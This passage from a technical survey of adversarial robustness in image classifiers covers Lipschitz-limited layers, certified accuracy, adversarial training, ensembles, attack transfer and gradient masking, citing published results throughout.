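where I is the identity matrix, ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a square matrix, the penalty is zero only if every singular value is 1, which means that the layer neither stretches nor shrinks any change. At a suitable step size, each training step on this penalty alone turns a singular value s into s + ½s(1 − s²). A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

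But training also has to reduce the classification loss, which may pull the weights away from values that keep the penalty low. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the singular values therefore end up only close to 1, so the penalty doesn't strictly limit how much the network can stretch a change. Small excesses also multiply across layers, so twenty layers that each stretch a change by 5% can together stretch it by a factor of 2.7.

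Another kind of penalty acts on the slope of the whole network, usually through the gradient with respect to the image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested one on CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Near each test image, they searched for the steepest change in the network's outputs per unit of pixel change. The penalty cut the average of these slopes from 426 to 29 and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 21%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94% to 81%. A gradient penalty controls the slope only at the training images, so the network can still be steep a short distance away or near new images.

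### Layers that cannot stretch a distance

A stricter method builds the limit into the layer. Training adjusts unconstrained parameters, and a fixed formula converts them into a weight matrix whose singular values never exceed 1. The simplest formula divides a matrix by its largest singular value. This prevents the layer from enlarging changes in its input, but it can shrink changes in every direction except the one the matrix stretches most. Over many layers, the differences between classes may fade too.

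Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances. One way to construct such a matrix is to take a square matrix of free parameters, subtract its transpose and apply the matrix exponential. For a layer with two inputs, the result depends on a single number a and is a rotation by the angle a. The layer remains a rotation for every value of a, so training cannot make it stretch distances.

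*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the conversion by starting with orthogonal matrices and multiplying them by a small rotation at each training step, which keeps them orthogonal. Small numerical errors build up, so the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

Convolutions are a problem for this approach. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned convolutions. Instead, it shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. Like ReLU,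 this function never increases a distance, but unlike ReLU, it preserves differences between negative values.

In such a network, an attack of length 0.14 cannot move any layer's representation by more than 0.14. Before the final pooling layer, random noise of the same length moves the representation about as far, because the layers up to that point preserve the length of nearly every small change. The design therefore rules out unusually large displacement as the reason any attack still changes the label.

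Transformers are harder to limit in this way. A standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant because it calculates its weights from the same input it applies them to. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A guarantee for each image

By the margin rule, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 assigns an input the same label after any change shorter than the margin divided by √2. Computing the margin, and therefore this guarantee, takes a single run of the network.

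Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34, about thirty times smaller, but its label is guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24, more than three times as far.

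A low Lipschitz constant is not enough to make a network robust, because scaling down all the scores lowers the constant without changing any predicted label. Training therefore also has to increase the margins between the correct class's score and the others, relative to the constant. One common method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so the loss is low only when that score exceeds the others by more than that amount.

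Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show how much the loss function matters. They designed one architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and trained it with different losses. One version labelled 93.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Another reached a *certified accuracy* of 61.7%, meaning that it labelled this share of images correctly and no change up to a Euclidean length of 36/255 could alter those labels. The architecture limited displacement equally in both versions, but they could not get both results from the same trained network.

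Randomised smoothing gives guarantees without limiting any layer. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary network on each copy and outputs the most common label. Let p and q be the shares of noisy copies that receive the most common label and the runner-up, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The label is then safe up to a distance of

(σ ÷ 2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q))

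where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.125, p at 90% and q at 10%, the safe distance is 0.16. The guarantee holds however far a change moves the network's hidden representations, because the averaging limits the slope of the final vote. Limiting hidden displacement is therefore not the only way to make a classifier robust. In practice, smoothing needs thousands of runs per image, and the guarantee is only probabilistic because p and q are estimates.

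Programs that calculate guarantees can also contain errors. Power iteration approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overestimates the safe distance. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues that exposed flaws in one widely known program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images up to a distance of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more images than the program had left uncertified.

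### How many images the guarantees cover

LipNeXt has some of the best published guarantees. The table compares its largest CIFAR version with BRONet, a 2025 network. Both were trained on extra images from a generative model.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
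| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

These limits are Euclidean lengths, and they are very small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each colour value by about two-thirds of a brightness step, and a change of 108/255 alters each by about two steps. For 37% of all test images, LipNeXt gives the correct label when the image is unaltered but cannot guarantee that label against changes of up to 108/255, though some of these images may be safe anyway.

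On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters labels 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a limit of 36/255. In an image of the usual size, that limit allows an average change of less than a tenth of a brightness step. Hu and colleagues trained another version for a limit of 1, which labels 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 22.4%.

Adversarially trained networks withstand much larger changes, but without guarantees. Brau and colleagues put the best measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%. This figure is not comparable with the certified figures because it is for the common limit of 8/255 on each colour value, which allows changes with a total length about twelve times 36/255.

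The guarantees therefore only partly confirm the claim that limiting displacement is a remedy. In practice, networks remain vulnerable because their margins on new images are often too small.

### What adversarial training does to representations

Adversarial training indirectly limits how far attacks move a network's internal representations. Cianfarani and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, the CKA similarity between the representations of original and attacked images was high in the early layers (up to the first third of the network in some cases) and fell almost to zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. Their CIFAR-10 plots cover about 80 layers, counting each pooling, activation and normalisation step as a layer.

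Yet the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell from 87.6% on unaltered test images to 44.2% under attack, even though most layers represented attacked and original images similarly. CKA can miss small but important movements, which may explain part of this result. Small margins on new images would also be consistent with it.

Adversarial training also changes how a network represents unaltered images. Cianfarani and colleagues gave the same unaltered images to an ordinary and an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and found little similarity between the two sets of representations. In the ordinary networks, neighbouring layers formed blocks with similar representations. These blocks largely disappeared with adversarial training, and even distant layers resembled each other. The effect grew with the strength of the attacks used in training. They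 suggest that adversarial training is a harder task that uses more of the network's capacity, leaving less for layers to specialise.

The later layers also overfit. After about 30 passes through the training data, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise while the training loss kept falling. From then on, the later layers' representations changed considerably, but the early layers' hardly did.

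### Attacks on the middle layers

Standard adversarial training uses attacks that raise the loss at the output. In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested adversarially trained networks against LAFEAT, an existing attack that also exploits features in the middle layers. LAFEAT lowered accuracy by about one to four percentage points more than AutoAttack did.

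LAFEAT also moved the middle layers' representations less, on average, than PGD did. Jin and colleagues found that an attacked image's representation was still nearest to the average representation of its true class more often under LAFEAT than under PGD, even though LAFEAT caused more wrong labels. This is direct evidence against explaining errors by displacement alone.

Jin and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. When searching for attacks to train on, they penalised displacement in the middle layers, so that the search also found attacks that work with little displacement. When updating the weights, they added a penalty that pulls each image's representation towards its class average. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, and TRADES penalises differences between the network's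 outputs for the original and attacked images.

| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 81.3% | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| TRADES | 82.5% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| MART | 81.1% | 44.4% | 40.1% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 81.8% | 42.5% | 43.1% |
| The same method combined with TRADES | 82.3% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

An attacker can choose the stronger attack, so the lower of the two robust accuracies is the one that matters. The new method raised it by about five points over standard adversarial training and by less than two over TRADES. In a wider network, the gain over standard adversarial training was only two points. Pulling representations together helps, but more than half of the test images are still misclassified under attack.

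### Shaping each layer's geometry

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, control the arrangement of the classes in every layer without training on attacked images. They train one layer at a time and then freeze it. Each layer's loss has two parts. The first is

|between-class distance ÷ within-class distance − α|

where both distances are squared and α is a target slightly above 1. The second part measures how well a fixed, random linear classifier can read the class from the layer. The ratio has the advantage that a layer cannot reduce the loss simply by shrinking all its values.

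On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the resulting networks withstood FGSM and random noise better than a network with ordinary training, and the deeper layers were more robust than the early ones. However, FGSM is a weak test. The networks use tanh, an activation function that becomes almost flat for large inputs, so the gradients can be too small to guide a gradient-based attack. The results are promising, but a claim of robustness would need support from tests with PGD, AutoAttack and an adaptive attack.

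### Whether image classes are far enough apart

If pictures of dogs and cats could be almost identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. To check for such near-identical pairs, Yang and colleagues found, for each image, the nearest image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack limit |
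|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, images from different classes are more than twice the attack limit apart, so an attacker working within that limit cannot turn two of them into the same image.

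Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable classifier exists if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. Moving the input by some distance changes each score by at most that distance divided by r.

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. For an unaltered dog picture, the dog score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. After an attack of size r, the dog score is at most 1 and every other score is at least 1, so an attack smaller than r can't change the label. On CIFAR-10, r would be about 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on attack size. This classifier is perfectly accurate and has low sensitivity near every image.

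Nobody can calculate these scores, because they require the distance to every possible picture of a dog, including those nobody has taken. With only the training images, the classifier becomes a nearest-neighbour method, and a new dog picture may well be closer to a training picture of a cat than to any of a dog. Yang and colleagues' proof therefore shows that robustness and accuracy are compatible on these datasets, but it does not show that a network can learn both from the available data.

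### Where the lost accuracy goes

Part of the apparent loss of accuracy from robust training may come from unfair comparisons. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones, notes that public leaderboards mix different architectures, so they do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. But robust training also lowers accuracy when the architecture stays the same, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

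The main problem in those experiments was poor generalisation from training images to new ones. With adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly, but only 83.5% of unaltered test images. Under attack, it scored about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, raised the best TRADES network's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images.

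Prach and Lampert explain why robust generalisation might need far more data. In their theoretical example, each input has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The large features determine the class through an arbitrary rule, like a long lookup table. The sign of the tiny feature also gives the class. An ordinary classifier can classify every input correctly using only the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the lookup table.

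With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and a robust classifier trained on it can do no better than chance on the rest. Its average robust accuracy is therefore below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this example. Prach and Lampert used principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on the remaining components still reached about 85% accuracy. The last 1,024 components contain only 0.02% of the variance, yet a network trained on them alone reached 39%. Small attacks can overwrite such faint patterns, so a robust network cannot rely on them. By contrast, the first 16 components contain 72%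 of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them reached only 43% on new images.

They then combined the 16 largest components with the faint ones and left out those in between. Ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, but robust accuracy was only 35%. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks use fragile patterns because these patterns predict the class.

Limited capacity does not seem to be the main obstacle. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, with guarantees against input changes up to a length of 1, but they did much worse on new images. Doubling the training data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points, while more computation helped much less. But extra data may not close the gap with a realistic amount of computation. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues that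 robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ calculations. The current best result, 74%, took about 10²¹.

### Why better robustness does not identify the cause

All these methods change several things at once. Adversarial training lowers displacement, but it also changes the margins and the features the network learns, and it may reduce superposition. Any of these changes could explain an improvement in robustness. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements show why sensitivity alone is a poor explanation. Slope here means the steepest change in the outputs they found near each test image, averaged over the images.

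| Training method | Slope | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 93.8% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| TRADES, low weight | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, high weight | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

Networks with lower slope generally have higher robust accuracy. But the gradient penalty and low-weight TRADES produced nearly the same slope, and low-weight TRADES had twice the robust accuracy. The difference must come from something else, such as larger margins or a slope that points in less harmful directions. The attack used only ten PGD steps, so all the robust accuracies are probably too high.

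Raising the weight of TRADES in a small MNIST network reduced both sensitivity and robustness. The slope fell from 9.7 to 2.9, and robust accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A network that responds less to all input changes can also respond less to the differences between classes.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tries to isolate the effect of sensitivity by changing only the type of the last layer. The new layer measures the distance from the last hidden representation to a central point for each class, instead of multiplying the representation by a weight vector for each class. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this network kept high accuracy under tiny attacks that made the standard version's accuracy collapse. Wang attributes the difference to the distances' lower sensitivity, and argues that this also makes classes harder to tell apart.

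But the comparison doesn't isolate sensitivity either. Let h be the representation and c a class's central point. The squared distance between them is ‖h‖² − 2h·c + ‖c‖², and the first term is the same for every class. The nearest central point is therefore the one with the highest value of h·c − ½‖c‖², so choosing it is ordinary linear classification. The label can depend on h in the same way with either layer. The gain must come from different weights, different features learned during training, or an attack that works less well on distances.

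### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would vary displacement while holding the features and margins fixed. Researchers could freeze the weights of one ordinary network and record the displacement at a middle layer for each successful attack. They would then split each displacement into two parts. One part lies along the directions that most affect the differences between class scores. Researchers can calculate these directions from gradients, and there are at most nine of them with ten classes. The other part is perpendicular to these directions and is probably much longer. Researchers would then add different displacements to the original representation and run the later layers on the result.

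| Displacement added | Length | Prediction if distance causes the error | Prediction if direction causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attack displacement | Full | Wrong label | Wrong label |
| Only the part at right angles | Nearly full | Wrong label | Correct label |
| Only the part along the score directions | Short | Correct label | Wrong label |
| Displacement from a harmless change, scaled to the same length | Full | Wrong label | Correct label |

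The later layers are not exactly linear, so the relevant directions can change as the representation moves. Researchers would have to add each displacement in small steps and recalculate the directions along the way.

Testing the remedy also requires training. Researchers could make two copies of the network, freeze the layers after the chosen one, and retrain only the earlier layers. They would penalise the part of the displacement at right angles to the score directions in one copy, and the part along those directions in the other. They would divide each displacement by the typical distance between unrelated images' representations, so that shrinking all of the layer's representations would not lower the penalty. They would compare the copies only if they still had similar accuracy, margins and representations on unaltered images.

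Finally, they would run new adaptive attacks on both copies. If total displacement matters, the first copy should become more robust, because the penalty removes most of the displacement. If only the second copy becomes more robust, reducing displacement helps only in the directions that can close the margin.

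## Ensembles of networks and of layers

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that produce one answer together, usually by averaging their class scores. Ensembles offer another test of the idea that adversarial errors occur because an attack moves internal representations far. If the attack moves each network's representations differently, the resulting score changes should mostly cancel out in the average, but averaging should not help if the attack pushes every network's scores towards the same wrong class.

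### What averaging can cancel

Suppose ten networks each score "dog" 10 higher than "cat", so the ensemble's lead for "dog" is also 10. An attacker who knows only the first network alters the image so that this network's lead falls by 20.

| Effect on the other nine networks | Average change | Ensemble's lead | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lead also falls by 20 | −20 | −10 | Cat |
| Each lead rises or falls by 4 at random | −2, give or take about 1.2 | About 8 | Dog |

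In the second case, the ensemble is safe only because the attacker ignored nine of its members. An attacker who knows all ten can follow the gradient of their average lead instead. Suppose N members have equal leads and flat boundaries, their gradients have the same length, and any two gradients have a cosine similarity of c. The shortest attack on the ensemble is then longer than the shortest attack on one member by a factor of

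√(N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × c))

| Similarity of the gradients (c) | 10 networks | 100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 (identical) | 1 | 1 |

Even if the gradients are unrelated, fooling ten networks takes a change only about three times as large as fooling one. If 1/255 per colour value is enough to fool each network, about 3/255 fools the ensemble, which is well within the usual limit of 8/255. If the gradients are even slightly similar, adding more networks soon stops helping, because the required change never grows by more than a factor of 1/√c.

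### Attacks that carry over to other networks

An attack *transfers* if it also fools a network it was not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third on the second. They then altered test digits just enough to fool the first network every time, and gave the altered digits to the other two.

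| Change to the digits | Errors, network trained on the same half | Errors, network trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful attack on the first network (about 0.06 per pixel) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same attack enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% is weak evidence that the attack is mostly peculiar to its target, because a minimal attack stops as soon as it fools the first network and so fails on any network whose boundary is slightly farther away in that direction. The enlarged attack is a better test of whether the two networks share a weakness. The shortest attacks on the third network had an average size of 0.058. If the boundary is flat, a change of 0.1 can reach it from that distance only if it points within about 55 degrees of the shortest route. Random directions in 784 dimensions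 are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so the two networks shared much of their weakness, even though they had no training digits in common.

Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their upper limits on how much each layer can magnify a change do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. How sensitive a network is does not determine which directions of input change it is sensitive to. Ilyas and colleagues found predictive but fragile patterns in image collections, and these may be one reason why different networks are sensitive to the same directions.

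How many weaknesses networks share also depends on how similar their training is. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many different changes to an image of a digit an attacker needs to fool most of a pool of networks. The paper's program looks for one change that fools as many networks as possible, sets those networks aside, and repeats the search on the rest. Pools with varied architectures and training required more changes than pools that differed only in their starting weights.

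They then trained 20 of the varied networks further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. After this, fewer changes were enough to fool 85% of the pool, but attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. So networks can come to share more weaknesses without each becoming easier to fool.

### Shared attacks without shared displacements

An attack can change two networks' scores by the same amount even if it moves their internal representations differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* for pairs of networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, suppose network A represents an image as (u, v) and uses u as its score, while network B represents it as (v, u) and uses the second number. An attack on the pixels that lowers u by 4 moves A's representation by (−4, 0) and B's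 by (0, −4). These displacements are at right angles, but both scores fall by 4, so averaging the scores does not reduce the drop.

Copying a displacement from one network to the other has a very different effect. Adding (−4, 0) directly to B's representation lowers v, which B's score ignores. Gupta and colleagues consider the case where B's representation has H values and is a random rotation of A's. The displacement that harms A most then has an effect on B whose average size is only about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on A, or 3.5% for 512 values, and it is as likely to help B as to harm it.

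They also tested ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They searched for a single change that would make networks classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Pixel changes fooled new networks about as often as the networks they were designed for, or slightly less often. Changes added directly to a hidden layer were much less successful on new networks, although those at the first layer sometimes worked. The permitted changes ranged from 0.25 to 1 per value, far above the usual limit, so the experiment does not show how well nearly invisible attacks transfer.

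These results make ensembles a weaker test of the hypothesis. If averaging fails, the members' scores must have moved together, but their representations may have moved in unrelated directions.

### Early claims for ensembles

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) described *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* as the first work to use ensembles as the only defence. They averaged the class probabilities of ten networks and attacked the ensemble using either one network's gradient or the average of all ten gradients. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies for networks that differed only in their starting weights.

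| Attack | Single network | Ensemble, one member's gradient | Ensemble, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| FGSM, limit 0.03 | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| Eight smaller FGSM steps, limit 0.02 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

An attacker who knows all ten networks can ignore nine of them, so the strongest attack with full knowledge must be at least as effective as any attack on one member. The 68.3% in the last row therefore shows that the search missed better attacks. Strauss and colleagues suggested that the members' gradients might point towards different solutions and interfere with each other.

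The loss function may also have contributed. With the standard loss, the gradient is close to zero when a network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Members that the attack has already fooled therefore dominate the average gradient, and the attack wastes its remaining steps on them.

Averaging makes some attacks harder. *Multi-attacks* (2023) looked for one change that would fool a classifier on many of 128 images at once, and found that the change worked on fewer images as more networks were averaged. But the benefit isn't reliable. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested programs that detect intrusions into computer networks. On a test set with transferred attacks, the ensembles had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) of 0.87, lower than that of some individual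 models.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that when a language model used several image networks, the least robust one limited the robustness of the whole system. An ensemble that averages class scores can have the same problem because the scores have no upper limit, so one badly fooled network can outweigh nine correct ones.

### Training the members to differ

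If shared weaknesses are the problem, training an ensemble's members to have different weaknesses might help. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) describes several such methods. ADP encourages members to disagree about the classes they do not choose, and GAL makes their gradients point in different directions. Adaptive attacks later broke both. The newer DVERGE trains members to rely on different fragile features. TRS makes members' gradients dissimilar and also limits how sharply each network responds to input changes, because its theory shows that both are needed to keep attacks from transferring easily between members.

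*Learning from Peers* (2025) mentions another method, LAFED, which makes the members' internal representations less alike. The example of networks A and B suggests this may not be enough, because their representations differ but every pixel attack works on both.

Many tests of diversity measure only whether an attack on one member fools the others. In *CEAR* (2026), attacks on one network at a time succeeded 46% of the time across an ensemble trained for diversity, compared with 60% for an earlier ensemble, SWEEN. The attacks transferred less, but the test does not show how well the ensemble would resist an attack on all its members at once.

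Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE on CIFAR-10. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on attacks designed for the others, but failed completely on attacks designed for it. They combined the three into a randomised ensemble, which picks one member at random to label each image. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under a PGD attack on the members' average loss, but only 14.9% under an attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed for such ensembles.

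If each attack had fooled only one of the three members, accuracy would have stayed near 58%, because the ensemble would have picked an unfooled member, with about 87% accuracy, two times out of three. So the new attack must often have fooled two or three members at once. Changes that fool several members were possible within the usual limit, even though attacks on one member rarely produced them.

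The PGD attack overestimated robustness because it follows the average gradient, which can point between the members' boundaries. Suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, each 0.9 away from the image, and the attacker may move the image by 1. A move halfway between the two directions covers only 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither classifier. A move straight towards one boundary fools that classifier, so the randomised ensemble is wrong half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, adjusting the change to the image to fool each one and keeping the adjustment only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

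ARC also reversed an earlier result. A randomised pair of ResNet-20s, with the second network trained on attacks against the first, had seemed to reach 61.1% robust accuracy, compared with 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network. Under ARC, the pair's accuracy was 40.7%, so adding the second network made the classifier less robust.

### Averaging displacements directly

In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) average internal representations instead of class scores. They shift the image by a few pixels in many directions, run every copy through the same network, undo the shift in each resulting representation, and average the results. Because the copies share one network, the displacements of their representations are directly comparable.

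If N displacements have similar lengths and are uncorrelated, their average is about 1/√N times as long as each one, or about 14% as long with 49 copies. To check whether the displacements are uncorrelated, Lao and colleagues attacked a vision transformer with full knowledge of the shifts and measured the correlation between the copies' displacements. The average correlation was 0.09 just after the image entered the network and between 0.21 and 0.41 in the later layers.

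They take these values, which are far below 1, as support for the assumption. But even modest correlations greatly reduce the cancellation. By the same formula as for the gradients, averaging 49 copies would leave 33% of the length at a correlation of 0.09 and 65% at 0.41. In a test with another network, averaging reduced the distance between the representations of original and attacked images from 12.30 to 2.12. That reduction would require almost uncorrelated displacements, so the amount of cancellation seems to depend heavily on the network and the attack.

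Robust accuracy improved moderately. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 46.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD. Averaging raised this to 55.2% when the attacker ignored the shifts and to 52.4% when the attacker took them into account. This is some evidence that reducing displacement helps, although averaging also changes the representations of unaltered images and increases the computation needed for an attack.

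### A vote among a network's own layers

In "Ensemble everything everywhere", Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to build a robust classifier from ordinary networks. They first trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and combined them by averaging. The ensemble was more robust than its members, but its accuracy still fell to about 0% at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Taking the median score for each class worked no better at that limit.

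They replaced the average with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one confident network or one class from dominating the vote. It has three steps:

1. Subtract each network's highest score from all of that network's scores, so its preferred class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any network now gives it.
3. Take the median for each class, and choose the class with the highest median.

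In the following example, an attack has fooled the third of three networks.

| | Dog | Cat | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network's scores | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Second network's scores | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Third network's scores | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| Average | 6.3 | 13 | 1.7 |
| Values after step 1 | 0, 0, −28 | −5, −3, 0 | −8, −7, −27 |
| Values after step 2 | 0, 0, −28 | −5, −3, 0 | −1, 0, −20 |
| Median | 0 | −3 | −1 |

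Averaging gives "cat" because the third network's score of 30 outweighs all the others. CrossMax gives "dog". It ranks "ship" second, although no network chose it, because two networks agree closely on how unlikely it is. The final values therefore depend partly on how much the networks agree, not only on confidence.

At a perturbation limit of 6/255, the ten ResNet-18s kept 17 times as much accuracy with CrossMax as with averaging. Swapping the first two steps of CrossMax reduced robust accuracy at 4/255 from 22% to 0%.

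Fort and Lakshminarayanan then applied the rule to the layers of a single network. Linear probes had shown that most layers still recognise the original class when an attack targets the final answer, so a vote among them might correct the error. Early layers are less accurate than late ones, so the vote used the third-highest value for each class instead of the median. In a ResNet-152, this vote kept some accuracy up to a limit of 5/255, while the last layer alone and a plain average of the layers lost theirs at around 3/255.

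The full defence also gives the network four versions of each image at once, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4 pixels. These versions include random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. The table shows the reported accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with changes to the image limited to 8/255.

| Version of the ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
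|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Four resolutions and a layer vote | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| CrossMax vote among three such networks | 71.9% | 48.2% |

These networks had no adversarial training, yet the CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the best on the public leaderboard. When the researchers altered an image to make the network choose a particular class, with no limit on the size of the change, the image began to look like that class, as often happens with robust networks.

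### Gradient masking and the re-evaluation

A defence has *gradient masking* if the gradient near an image does not point towards nearby adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks then fail even though the network is still vulnerable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking in this defence.

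In one test, the last layer of the defended network was retrained so that every image was known to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images. A plot of the loss around an image showed a surface covered in spikes, where following the gradient soon stops making progress. Keeping the random changes fixed made the surface much smoother.

CrossMax was the other source of masking. Its result for a class depends on only a few layers at a time, and a small change to the image can alter which ones, so the gradient keeps changing direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended to give the attacker a moving target like this, but it makes good attacks harder to find and does not remove them.

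Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and attacked it with methods increasingly suited to it. The main improvement was to compute the attack on a version that replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, then use the resulting images against the real defence.

| Attack at 8/255, each row adding to the one before from PGD on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
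| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over many random versions of the input | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A second attack, which part of the group had developed separately, lowered accuracy to 13.8% and 15.9%. Using the better of the two attacks on each image lowered it further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. Each figure comes from 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

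The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because of a programming error. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which could add another 8/255 to the previous result. The total change could reach 160/255, which is clearly visible. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

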